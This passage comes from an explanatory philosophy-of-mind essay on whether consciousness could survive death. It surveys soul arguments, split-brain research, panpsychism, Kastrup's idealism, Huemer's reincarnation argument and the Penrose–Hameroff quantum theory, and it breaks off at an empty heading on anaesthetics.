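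Immanuel Kant replied to Mendelssohn in the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787) that a simple thing can still have more or less of some quality. A note held on a flute can grow quieter until it is silent, without breaking into pieces. Consciousness also comes in degrees, as when someone dozes off, so a simple soul could fade continuously to nothing, as gradually as Mendelssohn required.

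Kant's reply shows only that a soul without parts could still fade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that arguments from simplicity are now out of favour. They also prove less than a believer wants. Mendelssohn's conclusion would hold even if the soul existed forever but never had another experience, and its owner would then be no better off than if death were oblivion.

### The unity of consciousness

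Someone watching a red bus go by sees its color and hears its engine in a single experience. William James imagined twelve men each thinking hard about one word of a sentence. None of them would think the whole sentence. Some dualists argue that the brain is in the same position, because each of its many cells handles at most a small part of the scene. They conclude that whatever experiences the whole scene must be one thing, and therefore can't be the brain.

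But a group can do things that no member does. A choir can produce a chord that no single singer produces, and it doesn't need an extra, invisible singer to do it. James's men don't form a single consciousness because their thoughts aren't connected in the right way, whereas brain cells are connected in many ways. If those connections produce the unity of consciousness, cutting enough of them should destroy it.

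To stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, though several smaller links remain. In the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues began testing these "split-brain" patients by showing each half of the brain something different. Whatever appears to the left of where a person is looking goes to the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. In most people only the left hemisphere can speak.

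*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical result. A patient sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says they saw "dog" but draws a fire when asked to draw it with the left hand, and never reports a hot dog.

Many people concluded that cutting the corpus callosum creates two minds. *Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) challenged this with two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. As expected, the patients could not compare things on the left with things on the right. But they could report whether something had appeared anywhere in view, and often where and what it was, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. The researchers concluded that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness. Oxford University Press (2017) summarises this as one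 agent who sees everything and controls the whole body but cannot integrate what it sees on the two sides.

Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) prefer a different explanation, cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up hints from what the other makes the body do. For example, the right hemisphere might tilt the head slightly, and the left could feel the tilt. Pinto's team also raised another possibility, according to Discover. Both patients had surgery decades earlier, so their brains might have found or grown other routes between the hemispheres.

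Bekir and colleagues tested patients whose operations were more recent. In one test, they touched a finger that the patient could not see, and the patient indicated the same place on that hand or the other. One patient, BT, still had about a centimetre of the corpus callosum.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| TJ | Completely cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
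| NR | Completely cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| LJ | Completely cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

When the researchers put an object in TJ's left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing, although she could locate touches perfectly well with that hand. The numbers for LJ are tiny, and NR copied block patterns equally well with either hand. Still, BT was strikingly different. He passed every test, although the researchers had expected him to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, by Santander and colleagues, used brain scans to show that a small remnant of the callosal fibers can keep the hemispheres working together.

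The dispute continued at a symposium in March 2026, whose abstracts are in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). Michael Miller reported that some of the new patients repeated Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes, and that they showed no sign of unified control. Edward de Haan, who worked with Pinto, still argued for a single conscious agent. Christof Koch argued that one mind becomes two when the surgeon cuts the last few fibres.

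None of these results requires a soul. If Miller is right, cutting nerve fibres divides a mind. If de Haan is right, consciousness stays whole without the corpus callosum, but the patients still have one brainstem and smaller links between their hemispheres. The tests also measure only what patients can do and report, so they can't settle whether TJ's left hand belonged to a second subject or to one subject who couldn't combine her experiences.

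### How defenders of the soul respond

Hershenov and Taylor, in *Split Brains*, take the second view. They think one soul has both streams of thought, but that two thoughts can affect each other only if the brain activity behind them is connected. They compare this to forgetting a name you knew yesterday, which nobody takes to mean that you have a new soul. If a soul can be cut off from some of its own thoughts over time, perhaps this can also happen at a single moment.

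This is a good defence of the soul, but accepting it means giving up the argument from unity. If a single soul can have experiences that never come together, then the brain's connections, rather than the soul, bring experiences together in the rest of us.

Hershenov and Taylor give a separate reason to believe in souls. A brain, like a cloud, has no exact edge. The collection of atoms in your head and the same collection minus one atom seem equally able to think, so if matter thinks, there may be countless thinkers in your head. If a single soul does the thinking instead, there is only one. But we count a cloud as one despite its inexact edge, and most physicalists would count thinkers the same way.

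Their defence also makes it harder to argue that consciousness survives death. They compare the soul to a mirror that reflects what goes on in the brain, and say that it can't think a thought once that thought's basis in the brain is gone.

### What makes a soul the same soul

Even if a soul outlasts its body, believers still have to explain what would make it the person who died. John Perry pointed out in 1978 that we recognise one another by our bodies and never by our souls, which nobody can see. He inferred that being the same person can't consist in having the same soul.

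Hasker replies that Perry confuses what identity is with how we find out about it. A teacher may be unable to tell which of two identical twins handed in the homework, but one of them did. Similarly, there could be a fact about whether a soul is your late aunt's even if no test could reveal it. This answers the charge that the idea is incoherent, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a medium has really reached her.

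Kant raised the possibility that each of us might have a long series of souls, each passing its memories to the next like a billiard ball passing on its motion, without our ever noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that nobody could hear Big Ben strike three times unless the same self had heard the first two. This is not very convincing, because a new soul with copied memories would seem to remember the first two strikes just as well. A better reply, also in the encyclopedia, is that something could be replacing your whole body every nanosecond without your noticing, and few people worry about that.

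Swinburne thinks souls are needed because people could be copied. If having your memories and character made someone you, then two people who had them would both be you, which is impossible because they are different people. So something else must determine which of them, if either, is you. Mellor answers that the same puzzle arises when a planet splits in two and each half gathers enough dust to match the original. Nobody thinks a soul determines which one is the original planet. Swinburne would say that the answer is arbitrary for planets but can't be for people.

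Even if he is right, having the same soul may not give people what they hope for. Boston Review retells Locke's argument, in which you discover that you have Socrates's soul but remember nothing of ancient Greece. Locke thought you would have no more reason to call yourself Socrates than to call yourself anyone else. Socrates, in turn, could take little comfort in knowing that you would one day have his soul.

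### What a bodiless life might contain

Even people who can make sense of a surviving soul may wonder what it would do without eyes, ears or hands. The Oxford philosopher H. H. Price gave a detailed answer in 1953. He imagined the dead living in a world of images, like a dream that like-minded souls share by telepathy. The images would include their own and other people's bodies, and a newcomer might take some time to realise that they had died.

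Price's story answers the objection that the idea of a bodiless life is meaningless. It also helps with Mellor's point that you can't be disposed to go home after a meeting if you have no body to take you there, since one of Price's souls could perhaps set off for an image of home. But the story is no evidence that such a place exists, and the only dreams we know about occur in people with working brains. Something would also have to keep the images orderly and shared, which Price said theists would ultimately credit to God.

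### How a soul could affect a body

In 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a soul that takes up no space could move a body. She reasoned that moving a body requires pushing it, and a soul has no surface to push with. Descartes never gave her a satisfactory answer. A dualist today can reply that not all causes work by pushing. The moon raises tides without touching the sea, and any explanation of causes eventually ends in basic laws.

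Jaegwon Kim's "pairing problem" is harder to answer. If two people fire rifles at the same moment and two targets fall, we can work out which shot hit which target by tracing the bullets' paths. If two souls decide at the same moment to raise an arm and two arms go up, there is no path to trace, because the souls are not in space. It is unclear what could make one soul move your arm and not your neighbour's.

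Hershenov and Taylor reply that God can simply join each soul to a body. A dualist who doesn't believe in God could treat each pairing as a basic fact, but that would mean a separate basic fact for every person who has ever lived, whereas one law of gravity covers every falling plate. The problem doesn't refute dualism, but it makes it more expensive. (Whether known physics leaves any room for a soul to act on the brain is a further question.)

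### Why many dualists rely on God

Even if Swinburne's argument works completely, it shows only that it is logically possible for a person to exist without a body. Mellor remarks that it is also logically possible for pigs to fly. The laws of nature may still require a working brain for every experience, and the evidence from anaesthesia and brain damage suggests that they do.

Swinburne largely agrees. He writes that he has not shown, and never meant to show, that the soul "will last for unlimited time." In his view, the body normally keeps the soul in existence, so the soul could outlast the body only if something else sustained it. According to a summary by Internet Infidels, Swinburne argues in *The Evolution of the Soul* that neither natural survival nor the evidence from parapsychology gives grounds to expect the soul to keep working without a brain, and he concludes that any argument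 for this must go beyond nature. Like Hasker, he thinks God could keep the soul going directly or by giving it a new body.

If there is an all-powerful God who loves people, survival after death becomes much more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such a God would probably want to give people more than one short life, especially those whose lives disease or war has ruined. It adds that so much suffering would be harder to reconcile with a good God if death were the end. This argument gives people a reason to expect an afterlife only if they already believe in God, because an atheist can explain the same suffering by supposing that no God exists to prevent it.

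Many believers in resurrection still want souls, partly because people whom God rebuilt from scratch might be only copies of the dead. Peter van Inwagen, a Christian who doesn't believe in souls, illustrates the problem with a story about monks who claim to own a manuscript in St Augustine's handwriting. They admit that it burned in 457 and say that God recreated it the next year. Van Inwagen objects that even God could have made only a perfect copy, because Augustine's hand never touched the new one. For people, a soul that existed throughout would avoid this problem.

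## Whether consciousness could continue without the person

People who believe in souls want whatever survives death to be the person who died. Some philosophers drop that requirement, and others try to meet it without a soul. If they are right, there will be consciousness after a person's death, but it may be hard to say whose it is or why the dying should look forward to it.

### Panpsychism and the combination problem

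If panpsychists are right, the electrons in a corpse still have whatever simple experience they had in the living brain. Neither death nor cremation destroys electrons, so some experience would survive every death. But presumably no electron has the person's memories. The person's experience depended on how the particles were combined, and death breaks up that combination.

Panpsychists have trouble explaining how simple experiences could combine. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms are altered when they form water but remain in it, whereas points of view don't seem to survive being combined. *The Universe in Consciousness* (Kastrup, 2018) sets out an argument for this by the philosopher Sam Coleman. In his example, one simple subject sees only red, another sees only blue, and they combine into a subject that sees purple. The colours may have blended, but neither of the original points of view survives,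 because each consisted of seeing one colour and nothing else.

William Seager has suggested that the small subjects stop existing when they fuse into a larger one. Coleman replies that they could not contribute anything to it as points of view, because part of being a point of view is being closed off from all others.

Closer To Truth speculates that solving the combination problem might give us new ideas about death, which reverses the process. But this reversal seems to end the person however combination works. If the small subjects were there all along, they remain after death but the large one doesn't. If they had fused, death might bring small subjects back, but none of them would be the person. Panpsychists therefore have a very hard problem to solve, and even then the only consciousness left after death would be like that of an electron.

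Some philosophers avoid the combination problem by starting with a single mind that belongs to the whole universe. They then have to explain how that mind came to contain billions of private ones.

### Kastrup's universal mind

The idealist Bernardo Kastrup thinks that only one consciousness exists and that matter is how its thoughts appear to us. In his view, our experiences are movements of this consciousness, as a dance is a dancer moving, and each living thing is a part of it that has become cut off from the rest.

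Kastrup models this on dissociative identity disorder, formerly known as multiple personality disorder. A patient with the disorder seems to have several personalities, or "alters", with different memories and behaviour. He says that in an ordinary mind, feelings, ideas and memories prompt one another, so any thought can eventually lead to any other. Dissociation cuts the links between one group of thoughts and the rest. He believes that something similar in the universal mind explains why you can't read a stranger's thoughts, and that a living body is what such a cut-off part looks like from outside.

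His most striking evidence is the case of a German woman, which doctors described in 2015. Some of her alters said they were blind, and others could see. When a blind alter was in control, her EEG lacked the activity that normally accompanies sight, even though her eyes were open.

Kastrup (2016), in *The Idealist View of Consciousness After Death*, reasons that if a living body is what dissociation looks like, the body's death must be what the end of dissociation looks like. He expects the dead to have a wider sense of identity, more memories and richer emotions. Kastrup (2024), in *The Phantom World Hypothesis of NDEs/OBEs*, proposes that a dying person's private memories rejoin the universal mind, where they link up with other people's memories like jigsaw pieces to form a map of the world. He calls this hypothesis "very highly speculative".

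On this view, a dead woman's memories of her husband would still exist, which panpsychism does not imply. But the mind containing them would also contain other people's memories, and would be no more hers than theirs. Kastrup describes death as an expansion, which suggests that she is still there to expand. That makes sense only if she was always the universal mind and her separateness was an illusion, which Kastrup accepts.

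Hankins (2018), in *Alters of the Cosmos*, finds the theory elegant but its problems "overwhelming". He asks why each of a patient's alters doesn't get its own body if dissociation produces bodies. Kastrup (2018), in *Response to Peter Hankins*, answers that the disorder is only an analogy, and that the equivalent of separate bodies would be separate processes in the patient's brain. Hankins also wonders why parts of a cosmic mind should look like evolved animals, and how sex could create a new one. Kastrup replies that evolution explains both, because he is only reinterpreting what life is, without changing the biology.

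These answers protect the theory from contradiction but don't give much reason to believe it. Kastrup (2020) argues in *The irony of Philip Goff's arguments* that the theory has an advantage over panpsychism, because we know that minds can divide but have no such evidence that they can combine. But every known case of dissociation has occurred in someone with a living brain, so these cases show at most that one brain can support several centres of awareness, not that a mind exists outside brains. Therapists also sometimes help a patient's alters merge, which looks like minds combining about as much as the disorder looks like a mind dividing.

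The barriers between alters may not be very solid either. In 2012 Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested patients who said that one of their personalities could not remember another's life. The patients' reaction times showed that they recognised the other personality's personal details.

Alzheimer's disease is as much of a problem for Kastrup's view as for the transmission theory, because people with the disease lose their own memories without gaining anyone else's. He also cites the psychedelic studies, but they support his view no better than they support the filter theory.

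### Clark and the gap that nobody experiences

Thomas Clark believes in neither souls nor a cosmic mind. Clark (1994), in *Death, Nothingness, and Subjectivity*, agrees with Epicurus that it is a mistake to imagine oblivion as a darkness the dead have to sit through. He then goes further and says that we should expect more experience after death, though not as ourselves. His argument is a thought experiment about a man called TC:

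1. Technicians suspend TC's life and restart it years later. He notices no gap. His last thought before and his first thought after seem to follow directly.
2. They do it again, but alter his memories and personality a little while he is unconscious. He still thinks he is TC and still notices no gap.
3. This time they alter him so much that everyone, including the man who wakes up, agrees that he is someone else. TC no longer exists, but nobody has experienced a gap.
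4. Finally, a careless technician lets TC die. Some time later, a new conscious being comes into existence somewhere else. Clark sees no important difference between this and the previous case, so again there is no gap.

Clark thinks the sense of always having been present, which every conscious being shares, continues after a person dies. He calls this "generic subjective continuity" and thinks it would hold even if the next conscious creature appeared millions of years later in another galaxy. Clark's *A Notable Theoretical Convergence* describes how Wayne Stewart independently developed much the same idea. Scientific American's *A Super-Simple, Non-Quantum Theory of Eternal Consciousness* also suggests that a new consciousness might in some sense join an old one across the gap between them.

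Clark is right that nobody experiences a gap in any of the four cases, but for different reasons. When TC wakes from suspension, the same man has had the experiences before and after it, and can remember the earlier ones. When TC dies and a stranger is born, nobody has both sets of experiences, so one could not follow the other for anyone. Similarly, if an orchestra finishes a concert in Vienna, another begins one in Tokyo a week later, and nobody attends both, then nobody sits through the silence in between, but the Tokyo concert is still not a continuation of the Vienna one.

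The gradual changes don't help, because small losses add up. Losing one hair doesn't make a man noticeably balder, but he can still end up bald. And if TC's experience did continue in someone else, it would be hard to say in whom, since roughly 250 babies are born every minute and billions of other people are already conscious.

Suppose you were the only conscious being left in the universe. If a child were born the day after you died, it would make a great difference to the universe, but all your experiences, including the last, would be exactly the same as if the child had never been born.

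Clark concedes much of this. He says he is speaking loosely when he tells "you" to look forward to anything, and that "there is no 'one' who survives". Taken strictly, his conclusion is that other people will go on having experiences, which believers in oblivion do not deny. His argument requires almost no controversial assumptions about the mind, but it gives a dying person no reason to expect further experiences of their own.

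### Zuboff's claim that everyone is you

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff claims that the experiences after your death will be yours, which Clark avoids claiming. As Closer To Truth explains his "universalism", an experience is yours only because of its immediacy, the way it is present from the inside. All experiences have that quality, so all are yours, and you are everybody. You don't notice because the contents of different minds are not connected. In the same way, a split-brain patient's speaking hemisphere may be unable to report what the other hemisphere saw.

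If Zuboff is right, you will survive for as long as anyone is conscious. This would count as personal survival, although you would keep none of your memories or character. The theory is compatible with physicalism and doesn't require souls, but it conflicts with the ordinary idea of a person, since it implies, for example, that a murder victim would live on as the murderer.

The argument is that because all experiences share a certain quality, a single subject must have them all. But every place is "here" to whoever is standing in it, and that doesn't mean there is only one place.

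Zuboff also argues from probability. On the usual view, you exist only because a particular sperm cell reached the egg first at your conception and at the conception of each of your ancestors. The odds against that are enormous. If you are everyone, you were bound to exist as long as anybody did, so he thinks your existence is powerful evidence for universalism. Michael Huemer makes a similar argument for reincarnation, which his critics have examined in detail.

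### Huemer's argument from being alive now

Huemer, in *Existence Is Evidence of Immortality*, argues that you will live again, infinitely many times:

1. Time is infinite in both directions.
2. In infinite time, every repeatable condition occurs again and again without end.
3. If people could live only once, the probability that you would be alive now would be zero.
4. You are alive now.
5. So the conditions for your existence are repeatable, and you will live infinitely many more times.

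In standard Big Bang cosmology, time began about 14 billion years ago. Huemer thinks a beginning of time makes as little sense as an edge of space, and notes that some physicists have proposed universes that go through endless cycles. For the second premise, he relies on Henri Poincaré's recurrence theorem, which shows that a physical system confined to a limited range of states will almost certainly return very close to its starting point, given enough time. He admits that a universe that expands forever might not meet this condition.

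The third premise is the unusual one. Suppose that you can live only once, and that the chance of your life beginning in this century was 1%. Nothing made earlier centuries less likely, so each of them had a chance of at least 1% too. You can't have been born in two of them, so we can add the chances together, and 200 centuries give a total of at least 200%, which is impossible. A smaller chance, such as 0.01%, reaches the same total over 20,000 centuries. If the past is infinite, the chance must therefore be zero.

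Let M be the hypothesis that people can live many times, O the hypothesis that they live only once, and L the fact that you are alive now. Given an infinite past, Bayes' rule says

P(M given L) = [P(M) × P(L given M)] / [P(M) × P(L given M) + P(O) × 0] = 1

Even someone who gave M a one-in-a-million chance at the start should end up certain of it, provided that P(L given M) is above zero. Huemer compares this to being kidnapped by one of two demons. The first frees you if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, which has a probability of 1/1024. The second frees you only if it lands heads infinitely many times in a row. If you walk free, you can be sure that it was the first. (Someone who doubts that the past is infinite can escape the conclusion by giving up the infinite past instead.)

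Nothing has to persist between these lives. The right particles eventually come together again by chance, and Huemer says the result could be you. One objection is that it would be only a copy, like a repainted *Mona Lisa*. Huemer answers that one thing can have separated parts. A suit is still one suit when the jacket is at the dry cleaner's, and perhaps a person can have gaps in time, just as a suit can have gaps in space. He has since restated the argument in *Disembodied Souls Are People Too* on Fake Nous, where he also defends the existence of souls that determine which person is which.

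### What Huemer's critics say

Täljedal (2020), in *A Note on Huemer's Claim to Immortality*, objects that the probability of your being alive in any given century is infinitely small rather than zero. But as Jäger (2021) notes in *Immortal Beauty*, if that probability is infinitely small on the view that people live only once and ordinary on the view that they live many times, the comparison would still overwhelmingly favour many lives. Täljedal's better objection is that even if you live infinitely often, we can't say how likely you are to be alive in a particular century. Jäger agrees that Huemer needs an argument here.

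Jäger's own objection is that Huemer leaves out part of the evidence. He imagines a lottery with 100 tickets and either one winner or ten. The organiser picks a winning ticket at random and announces that it is number 34. Ticket 34 was more likely to win if there were ten winners, but the organiser was then less likely to pick it. The two effects cancel out, so the announcement is no evidence of how many winners there were.

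Similarly, you know that you are alive in this century, but you also know that this century is the present one. In a universe that lasts 100 centuries, the sums are:

| | If you live in one century | If you live in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that you live in this particular century | 1/100 | 1/10 |
| Chance that it is the present one, if you live in it | 1 | 1/10 |
| Chance of both | 1/100 | 1/100 |

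The evidence is equally likely either way. With infinitely many centuries, both totals are zero, and being alive now still doesn't favour reincarnation.

Jäger starts from a well-known puzzle in which researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads, or twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Many philosophers think that when she wakes, she should give heads a chance of only one-third, because tails produces more awakenings. Jäger argues that if they are right, then by the same reasoning, someone who knows that God tossed a coin and gave her one life for heads or infinitely many for tails should be certain of tails.

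Our situation is different, because reincarnation would not increase the number of conscious lives. That number depends on physics and biology, and theories of reincarnation differ only over which lives belong to the same person. Jäger concludes that our being alive is probably not evidence of reincarnation. The same reply seems to work against Zuboff, whose view assigns all conscious lives to one person without adding any.

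McCutcheon (2020), in *Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Anyone who thinks "I exist now" is right, whether people live once or many times, so the thought isn't evidence for either theory. Huemer had already answered objections of this kind by saying that your existence is obviously evidence that your parents weren't infertile. McCutcheon replies that infertility is a fact about your own circumstances, and the people it would have prevented aren't around to ask the question. But theories about whether people can live again concern the whole world, and people would be around to ask under either theory.

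### Parfit on what matters in survival

Even if one of these views were true, it might not give people what they want from survival. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. They couldn't both be Parfit, but he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and he thought a second success could hardly make the result as bad as death.

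Derek Parfit concluded that what matters is that someone in the future inherits your memories, intentions and character, even if that person isn't you. He didn't mind how they were passed on, and would have accepted a machine that scanned his body, destroyed it and built a replica elsewhere.

Even if panpsychism is true, a dead person's electrons inherit none of this. Neither does the stranger born after TC's death, so Clark's thought experiment, though modelled on Parfit's, leaves out what Parfit thought was important. On Zuboff's view, you are literally the stranger who outlives you, even though the stranger inherits nothing from you. On Parfit's view, learning this should comfort you about as much as learning that you have Socrates's soul.

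Huemer's case is less obvious. Some of your future duplicates might seem to remember your whole life. But even a perfect duplicate would have those memories by chance. It would have had them if you had never lived, so it inherits nothing from you. Parfit's replica, by contrast, has Parfit's memories because the machine copied them from him.

Kastrup's view comes closest to personal survival, because the memories in his universal mind come from the people who died. But most people who hope for an afterlife want to see their parents again or find out how their children's lives turn out. They would need to keep their attachments and their own point of view as well as their memories. Kastrup's universal mind would remember your children along with everyone else's, and would have no particular reason to look for yours.

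Parfit found some comfort in his theory. Once he stopped believing he was anything more than his body and a series of connected experiences, his death seemed less bad to him, although he did not expect to experience anything after it.

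## Quantum processes inside neurons: the Penrose–Hameroff theory

Some people hope that quantum physics could carry a person's consciousness past death. The best-known proposal of this kind builds on orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), a theory by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff that consciousness comes from quantum events inside brain cells. Orch OR itself is about living brains, but Hameroff later added, without Penrose, the idea that consciousness might leave the brain at death.

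### Superposition, collapse and decoherence

In quantum physics, a particle can be in a superposition, which is a combination of two states, such as being here and being there. According to *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021), physicists have put rubidium atoms into superpositions of places about half a metre apart.

Anyone who measures an atom's position, though, finds it in only one of the two places, at random, and the superposition ends. This change from several possibilities to one is called collapse. Physicists disagree about what causes it and even about whether it happens, since some think every possibility comes true in its own branch of the universe.

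Decoherence is much less controversial. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, describes a tiny grain in a jar of water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule to hit the grain carries away information about the grain's position. The superposition has then spread into the surroundings, and nobody can detect it by looking only at the grain. Decoherence happens very quickly in warm, crowded places, which is why many quantum computers have to be kept extremely cold.

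### From mathematics to microtubules

Penrose started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Much simplified, his reasoning has five steps:

1. Take any consistent set of rules for proving things about whole numbers that a computer could follow. If the rules can handle basic arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that they can't prove.
2. A mathematician who understands the rules can see that this statement is true.
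3. So the mathematician isn't just following those rules, whatever they are.
4. So understanding isn't computation, and must involve a physical process that no computer can simulate.
5. Known physics contains no such process, but nobody fully understands collapse, so the process may be there.

But the mathematician can see only that if the rules are consistent, the statement is true, and people can be wrong about whether rules are consistent. Gottlob Frege trusted the rules of his system of logic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. If human reasoning follows a very complicated set of rules, perhaps nobody can be sure that those rules are consistent.

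Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness* objects that quantum computers can't compute anything that an ordinary computer can't, although they are sometimes faster. Penrose can accept this, because he thinks no computer can simulate collapse itself. But in standard quantum physics the outcome of a collapse is random, so he needs a new law of nature that nobody has yet written down. He would also need a further argument to get from understanding mathematics to experience in general, because someone who can't do arithmetic can still feel a toothache.

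Penrose thinks that gravity causes collapse. In Einstein's theory, mass curves space-time, so an object in two places at once would curve it in two ways at once. Penrose argues that this is unstable and lasts on average for about

τ = ħ / E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. It is larger when more mass is in superposition or, up to a point, when the two positions are further apart, and a larger E_G means an earlier collapse. A lone electron in superposition might last ten million years.

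Other physicists, including Eugene Wigner for a time, suggested that conscious observers cause collapse. Penrose reversed this and proposed that each collapse of the right kind causes a moment of experience, or is one.

Hameroff suggested that this might happen in microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape and move materials around. They are made of a protein called tubulin. In Orch OR, tubulins in many neurons enter a shared superposition, and something shields them from their surroundings until gravity collapses it. Signals between neurons "orchestrate" the process by influencing which superpositions form. The collapse produces a moment of experience and affects how the neurons fire next, and then the cycle starts again.

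Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, estimate that a superposition of a billion tubulins would last 500 milliseconds. Since ħ is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, that corresponds to an E_G of 2.1 × 10⁻³⁴ joules. Each tubulin adds about the same amount, so 20 billion of them would have twenty times the energy:

τ = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) / (4.2 × 10⁻³³) = 0.025 seconds

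This gives 40 collapses a second, which matches a brain rhythm that Hameroff and Penrose associate with consciousness. They estimated that the 20 billion tubulins would be spread over about 20,000 neurons, as McQueen (2023) recounts in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* The energy involved is about a trillionth of the heat energy of a single molecule at body temperature, so the tubulins would need very good shielding.

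### How long a superposition could last in the brain

Tegmark calculated that quantum superpositions in neurons would not last long enough to play a role in thought. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have the same million ions on both sides at once. He found that collisions with other ions and with water would destroy this superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he considered a travelling kink of electric charge in two places at once. A single nearby ion would destroy that superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas thoughts take at least a hundredth of a second.

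Hagan and his co-authors agreed with Tegmark about firing neurons, which play no quantum role in Orch OR, but objected that his microtubule calculation used the wrong model. In Orch OR, each tubulin is in two shapes at once, and its atomic nuclei shift by only about the width of a nucleus. Tegmark had assumed a shift of at least 24 nanometres, roughly ten million times as far. When they corrected this and allowed for nearby charges partly cancelling out, they got a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. A gel of the protein actin around the microtubules might raise it to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds.

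Hagan and colleagues also noticed that, under Tegmark's formula, superpositions last for less time as the temperature falls, the opposite of what happens in laboratories. The criticism is fair, but they concede that their corrected formula has the same defect, so it also counts against their estimates of longer durations.

Other calculations have given different answers. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 recalculation, gave 10⁻⁹ seconds for one model of the interaction and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for another.

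These numbers matter because, in Penrose's formula, larger superpositions collapse sooner. The sooner decoherence occurs, the more tubulins must take part for gravity to cause the collapse first. The last column of the table shows how many are needed, scaled up from 20 billion tubulins at 25 milliseconds.

| Estimate for microtubules | How long a superposition lasts | Tubulins needed for gravity to end it by then |
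|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Hagan and colleagues, without gel | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds | 5 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹³ |
| Hagan and colleagues, with gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds | 5 × 10⁹ to 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| *Quantum Models of Mind* | 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻⁹ seconds | 5 × 10²⁴ or 5 × 10¹⁷ |

A whole brain contains roughly 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ tubulins. If Tegmark is right, then even all of them together would be too few.

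Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, explain that from 2014 Hameroff and Penrose changed their requirement to a much shorter time of about 10⁻⁷ seconds, which needs around 10¹⁵ tubulins. That would mean ten million collapses a second, far faster than anything in ordinary experience. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that slower rhythms arise as beats between slightly different frequencies, like the slow throb of two piano strings that are almost in tune.

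The shorter time is easier to reach, and Ma and Wang report an experiment in which a quantum state in microtubules lasted about 10⁻⁸ seconds. This is far longer than Tegmark's estimate, but it was a state of electrons excited by light. The experiment didn't show a tubulin's mass in two places at once, which Penrose's formula requires.

Tegmark also argued, without relying on any particular estimate, that even if some part of the brain could stay in superposition for a long time, it would decohere as soon as it communicated with ordinary neurons. Hagan and colleagues answer that the actin gel could set while the microtubules compute and then melt to let signals in and out. Doing this 40 times a second would already be difficult for a gel, and ten million times a second is very hard to believe, so the newer version of the theory probably needs a different answer.

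### The underground search for radiation

Nobody has tested Penrose's formula directly. He and several colleagues once proposed putting a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms into a superposition, which should collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds. The mirror would be tens of billions of times heavier than the large molecules that physicists have put in two places at once.

Donadi and colleagues instead looked for a side effect of collapse. The physicist Lajos Diósi had independently arrived at much the same formula as Penrose but, unlike Penrose, also described how collapse happens. In his model, matter is constantly jolted in tiny, random ways. Jolted electric charges give off radiation, so every object should emit very faint X-rays and gamma rays.

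The researchers put a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where the rock blocks nearly all cosmic rays, and recorded for about 62 days. They counted 576 events in the chosen energy range and expected 506 from ordinary radioactivity. The amount of radiation the model predicts depends on a length, R₀, that measures how spread out each nucleus is. Penrose's method gives an R₀ of about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres for germanium. Putting that value into the team's published formula for the expected signal gives about 144,000 events. The results were compatible only with an R₀ at least eleven times larger.

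In October 2026, members of the team, with Diósi as a co-author, published a clarification titled *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026). They report that XENONnT, a dark matter detector, has since raised the minimum R₀ about another eightfold. But these experiments rule out Diósi's model of collapse only for small values of R₀. Curceanu and colleagues stress that the experiments did not test Penrose's formula by itself, because the formula does not imply any radiation.

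McQueen describes how Maaneli Derakhshani and colleagues applied the Gran Sasso result to Orch OR in 2022. A larger R₀ makes the model consistent with the missing radiation but also makes collapse slower. Instead of 20 billion tubulins, a superposition would then need about 4 × 10²³ to collapse within 25 milliseconds, thousands of times as many as a brain has. Orch OR therefore faces a serious problem if it relies on Diósi's model.

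McQueen accepts the calculation but points out that nobody had advocated this version of Orch OR. Penrose thinks collapse works backwards in time. When a particle's superposition ends, it becomes true that the particle was always roughly where it ended up, so nothing jolts it and it gives off no radiation. He has not given this idea an exact mathematical form, so the Gran Sasso result does not rule it out, but the idea is also hard to test in any other way.

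### Experiments with anaesthetics

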